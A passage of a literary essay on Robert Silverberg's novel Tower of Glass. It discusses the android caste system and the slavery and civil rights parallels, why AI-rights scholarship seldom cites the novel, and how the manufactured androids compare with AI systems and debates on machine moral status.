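Wartick calls the android classes a kind of caste system, and androids do much to maintain it. When the block falls, the gammas keep working because they have neither the authority nor the motivation to stop, and the betas step back as soon as an alpha arrives. In the chapel at the tower, lower androids don't speak to Watchman or look straight at him (chapter 16). Their scripture supports the caste system. In chapter 14, Krug tells the first gamma to obey without complaint and be happy in his work, and tells the first alpha that his mind will equal a human's.

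Alphas also help to run the slave economy. No more than half a dozen humans work at Duluth, where alphas manage most of the production. When Krug wants 50 percent more workers for the tower, Lilith gets the order and grumbles about having to find so many qualified betas (chapter 22).

When Manuel tells Lilith in chapter 7 that he supports full equality for androids, she asks whether he means alphas, and he starts to stammer. She jokes that all androids should be equal to humans, but alphas should be more equal than others, like the pigs in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*. She suggests that an oppressed group may have its own class distinctions.

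Lilith plans to educate Manuel politically by making him see the misery of the gamma quarter. His alpha disguise for the visit in chapter 25 is well chosen, because an alpha is nearly as much an outsider there as a human would be. The trip gives Manuel a reason to speak up, but the gammas don't know that Lilith is using their misery to recruit him.

The religion has a better claim than the Android Equality Party to represent androids, because many gammas belong to it, whereas the marchers in Geneva are all alphas. An alpha who claims equality because he is as intelligent as a human also gives humans a reason to keep the less intelligent gammas as property.

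### Slavery and civil rights

The publisher, Open Road Media, describes the androids as "genetically engineered human slaves". Fileclerk makes the same comparison, telling Watchman that American slavery rested on property law, exactly as theirs does, and that it ended after years of campaigning and a war. Watchman replies that the slaves did none of the political work, but stayed where they were and suffered until white people understood their sin. He is wrong about the history. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, was one of the leading abolitionists, and about 180,000 black soldiers served in the Union army. Even Fileclerk gives the credit to a few intelligent whites. Watchman needs his version because it makes patience look like a strategy that has worked before.

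Silverberg also builds the parallel with racial slavery into the setting. By 2218 human populations have mixed so thoroughly that people from Karachi and Minneapolis look much alike, though a few distinct groups are preserved as tourist attractions (chapter 7). Krug gave the androids red skin so that everyone could tell who was property, and he gave his alphas thin lips and narrow Caucasian noses (chapter 2). Many people regard sex between humans and androids as dirty, and Lilith suspects it is the last perversion left. The US Supreme Court had struck down state bans on interracial marriage in 1967, two years before Silverberg wrote the book. The beta with the broken back is called Caliban, like the enslaved islander in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*.

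The parallel between androids and black Americans is unfortunate in one respect. Racists falsely claimed that black people were naturally less intelligent and fit only for labour, but the novel's gammas really are less intelligent and fit only for labour, because a company designed them that way. If the androids are read simply as stand-ins for black Americans, the novel implies that the racists were right. It is safer to read the parallel as one between two systems of ownership, which is how Fileclerk uses it.

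Clissa's death, which SFF Remembrance finds awkward, also weakens the parallel between the androids and oppressed people. Because the androids kill someone who stood up for them, readers could easily conclude that the humans were right to fear androids.

Clissa's sympathy for the androids does not save her from being killed by them, which the text explains fairly well. The march in Geneva resembles the civil rights movement, but the revolt resembles a slave rebellion, and slave rebellions have not always spared kind households. In Virginia in 1831, Nat Turner's rebels killed the family of Joseph Travis, whom Turner later described as a kind master. Clissa, too, lived in a house full of androids who brought her drinks and worked her furniture. Watchman had left before she gave her speech about the androids' names and dreams, and Silverberg mentions no other android in the room. Her killers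 may not have known what she thought of them, and even if they did, she had not freed anyone.

This explains Clissa's death without excusing it. Her death doesn't count against the androids' claim to be people unless humans are judged by the same rule. Humans in the novel kill androids out of temper, by mistake and to save time on a building site, and no one suggests that humans should lose their rights for it. But Clissa is the only human in the early chapters who sincerely says that androids are people, and Silverberg leaves readers to work out this argument for themselves.

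## Do people who write about AI cite the novel?

Very few seem to, judging by the obvious places to look. Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) covers about sixty years of academic debate about rights for artificial beings, and its main text doesn't mention Silverberg or *Tower of Glass*. It also doesn't mention "Good News from the Vatican" (1971), Silverberg's short story about the election of a robot pope, which in one way suits the subject better because the pope is a machine. Schwitzgebel and Garza don't discuss the novel either. A web search for the novel on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of advanced AI, finds book reviews on other sites but no LessWrong post.

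A book or footnote that a web search doesn't reach may still discuss the novel. But no source so far shows that Silverberg influenced anyone in the field, even where the same ideas come up. In 1981, the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig published one of the first detailed articles on the legal future of AI. According to Harris, it considered several kinds of precedent, including the laws on slaves and children. Fileclerk appeals to both in chapter 13. They are the natural comparisons for anyone thinking about a person whom someone has made and owns, so Lehman-Wilzig could easily have arrived at them without reading Silverberg.

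### What they cite instead

Harris also searched the full texts of 270 academic publications on the moral consideration of artificial beings and found the phrase "science fiction" in 101 of them. The counts for particular authors and works were:

| Search term | What it refers to | Publications, out of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | Isaac Asimov, author of the robot stories | 71 |
| Frankenstein | Mary Shelley's novel and its many adaptations | 30 |
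| Star Trek | television and film series | 23 |
| R.U.R. | Karel Čapek's play about factory-made workers | 19 |
| Terminator | film series | 18 |
| Ex Machina | film | 17 |
| Star Wars | film series | 16 |
| A Space Odyssey | Stanley Kubrick's film and Arthur C. Clarke's novel | 14 |
| Westworld | film and television series | 14 |
| The Matrix | film series | 13 |
| Real Humans | Swedish television series | 7 |
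| Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep | Philip K. Dick's novel | 6 |
| Bladerunner | film of Dick's novel | 4 |

The search terms did not include Silverberg's name, so some of the 270 could still mention him in passing. Running the same search for his name would show whether any do.

The counts are rough, because Harris didn't check the matches by hand. The film's title is properly *Blade Runner*, in two words, so a search for "Bladerunner" probably missed some references to it. Dick's influence also goes a little beyond the six publications that give his title in full. Harris discusses a 2011 master's thesis on the moral standing of machines called *Do Androids Dream of Electric Shocks?*

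A mention also doesn't mean a writer used the work to think about rights. Asimov leads by a wide margin, presumably because of his Three Laws of Robotics, which mostly protect humans from robots. Harris finds that writers usually mention *Star Trek*, *Star Wars* and *Terminator* only as familiar examples of artificial beings. One *Star Trek* episode, "The Measure of a Man" (1989), is very close to the case of Cassandra Nucleus. In it, a hearing must decide whether the android officer Data is the property of Starfleet. Harris doesn't count the episode separately, so it's unclear how many of the 23 publications refer to it.

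*R.U.R.* is the work in the table most similar to *Tower of Glass*. Čapek's robots are also made of artificial flesh, a Humanity League campaigns on their behalf, and they rise against their makers. Philosophers took up the play early. Harris quotes Sidney Hook, who wrote in 1960 that the situation in *R.U.R.* "may someday come to pass". Ten years before Silverberg's novel came out, writers already had a famous story about a revolt of manufactured workers.

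Some AI researchers instead use fiction to test language models. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, recall the key moments, and write alternative decisions for each. The resulting benchmark covers 824 works, including 95 scientific books, and has 9,056 questions. People then chose the decisions they would want a machine to make. On the questions where people agreed, the machines in the stories had made an acceptable choice only 21.2 percent of the time. A current language model chose acceptably 79.4 percent of the time, and 95.8 percent when given a list of principles drawn from the same fiction.

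*Tower of Glass*'s inclusion among the 824 would mean little, since a language model drew up the list and the researchers worked from its memory of the plots. The novel is also a poor fit for the exercise, because Sermanet and colleagues want to know what a machine should do, whereas Silverberg is at least as interested in what its owner should do. One rule the model derived from *R.U.R.* reads, "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." The researchers give it as an example of a rule that leans towards conflict. If Krug's androids had followed it, there would have been no massacre and Clissa would have lived, but the rule doesn't address whether Krug may own them.

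### Why not Silverberg?

Any explanation for the lack of mentions is guesswork, and it may not need much explaining. Dick's novel is far better known than Silverberg's and was made into a celebrated film, yet its full title appears in only about one in 45 publications. A less famous novel on a similar theme could easily go unmentioned.

The people in this field have also been bad at finding one another's work, let alone old novels. By Harris's count, other writers cited Lehman-Wilzig's article only seven times before 2007. When the law professor Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI could become a legal person, he cited none of the half-dozen earlier articles on such questions that Harris lists. (His own article did much better, perhaps because it appeared in a mainstream law review.)

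Bad timing probably contributed. Harris says the literature began growing rapidly around the turn of the century, and Jo Walton found *Tower of Glass* out of print in 2011. SFF Remembrance makes the same complaint about Silverberg's books in general. A scholar looking for an example in those years would have found *Star Trek* much more easily. Most of the works in the table are films or television series, or have famous film versions.

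The novel is also hard to cite briefly. A writer can summarize Asimov's laws in a footnote, or mention *R.U.R.* as the source of the word "robot". To explain why Watchman's faith matters, a writer has to describe the vats, the chapels, the political party and the shunt, which shifts the article's focus from AI to Silverberg.

Two other explanations are less convincing. One is that the novel isn't good enough. Speculiction's *Review of Tower of Glass by Robert Silverberg* (2018) ranks it a little below Dick's and below Brian Aldiss's story "Supertoys Last All Summer Long". That ranking is debatable, but *Terminator* is cited eighteen times for reasons other than its subtlety. The other explanation is that Silverberg's androids are biological and AI is not. This may have put off some readers, but people still cite *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, whose artificial beings are also biological.

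If scholars do cite the novel, they may be bioethicists, because Krug's business is synthetic biology, the engineering of new living things. Ethicists have asked whether people might misjudge the moral status of such creations, but Harris finds that they did so largely apart from the debate about AI. Only 11 of the 270 publications contain the phrase "synthetic biology".

### Reviewers, publishers and billionaires

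People who write about the book itself sometimes connect it with AI. The abstract of Weller's reference entry lists "the ethical implications of artificial intelligence" among its themes, although the plot summary below it more accurately describes the androids as artificial humans. The Bob on Books review, written 46 years after the novel came out, mentions lifelike robots and cloning, which is the better match, and says the story was more relevant by then than in 1970. Readers on Goodreads more often bring up Philip K. Dick, *Blade Runner*, slavery and the civil rights movement, though one, writing in Portuguese in 2016, remarks that the relationship between humans and androids is becoming less and less speculative.

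Others have modernised Krug. The novel's publisher, Open Road Media, calls him "the Bill Gates of the era" and says he built his empire "on the backs of his products", the androids. The e-book listing on OverDrive, a library lending service, calls him a "billionaire tech entrepreneur". *Novel Review* jokes that the hero is Elon Musk, "here called 'Simeon Krug'". Silverberg can't have had either man in mind, because Gates was fourteen and Musk had not been born when *Galaxy* began the serial in the spring of 1970.

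Musk is the better comparison of the two, because he also builds rockets and thinks that humanity has to leave Earth. Neither comparison is much help in understanding Krug as a maker of minds, though. The head of an AI company presumably thinks about AI for most of the day, while Krug thinks about the androids as little as he can, because he sees them as a finished invention that pays for the tower.

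### How far the androids resemble AI systems

The novel's best parallel with AI concerns what owners want. Harris quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who observed in 1960 that people expect a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that the two don't go together well because a more intelligent slave will insist more on doing things his own way. Krug has this trouble with Watchman. He needs a foreman clever enough to run the whole site, but a foreman that clever can also hide a chapel there and spend months trying to win over Krug's son. AI developers have a similar problem, because customers want a system that can work for a long time without supervision, which also gives it more chances to do something nobody asked for. Wiener considered only whether slavery works, and set aside its cruelty because he didn't suppose that anyone would feel responsible for a machine's welfare.

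Krug's androids and language models are also both made from human material. Krug's company alters human DNA to get faithful workers. Kat Hooper, at Fantasy Literature, suggests that Krug may not have realised that human DNA would also bring ambition and a wish to worship. Developers of language models start with a vast amount of human writing and then train the model to be a helpful assistant. The writing is full of people who want freedom, fear death and pray, and a model that learns grammar from it can also learn to talk like those people.

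But it doesn't follow that the model wants or fears anything, which weakens the comparison. Silverberg tells much of the story from inside Watchman's head, so readers follow his worries and can see that he is conscious. Nobody can read an AI system's mind this way. Researchers can study the activity inside a model, but they disagree about whether any such activity would amount to experience.

The androids' bodies also make their case easier. One speaker in a 1960 debate that Harris describes thought a machine made of protein might be conscious, but would then be a man-made animal. He thought a machine made of vacuum tubes could not be conscious, and offered no proof beyond common sense. Someone who held his view could support freeing every android in the novel and still have no concern for computers. Someone who thinks the material doesn't matter still has to find out what a given computer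 program has in common with Watchman.

In the same debate, the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking it whether it is a person. He would count the first robot to say yes as a person. The androids would be hard to teach not to lie, since they lie to humans whenever the chapel is at risk. A language model's answer is not very informative either way, because it learned to talk from people, who nearly all say yes, and its developers may then have trained it to say something else. The androids' religion is better evidence of a mind, because nobody trained them to believe in it. If a chatbot expressed devotion to the company that made it, its training would be the first explanation to check.

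Some philosophers would rather not depend on knowing what goes on inside a machine. Harris describes a 2010 paper by Mark Coeckelbergh, who proposes giving robots moral consideration according to how they appear to the people in society who deal with them. People can apply this approach now, but *Tower of Glass* shows a danger in it, because the manufacturer controls the appearance. The red skin that Krug chose for the androids probably makes it easier for his guests to watch them die. An AI company likewise decides whether its product has a face, a name or a pleasant voice. It could use these features to make customers care about a system that feels nothing, or omit them from a system that suffers.

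The novel is least useful on the question of what counts as killing a program, which hardly arises for living bodies. Harris finds 13 publications that use the term "mind crime", which writers apply to destroying conscious simulations or making them suffer. In the novel, the alpha who replaces Cassandra Nucleus is plainly somebody else, but a company that shuts down a language model can usually start the same model again from a stored copy, or run thousands of copies at once. Fiction about copied minds is more helpful here than anything in Silverberg. In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas" (2014), for example, a digital copy of a woman has to run her household.
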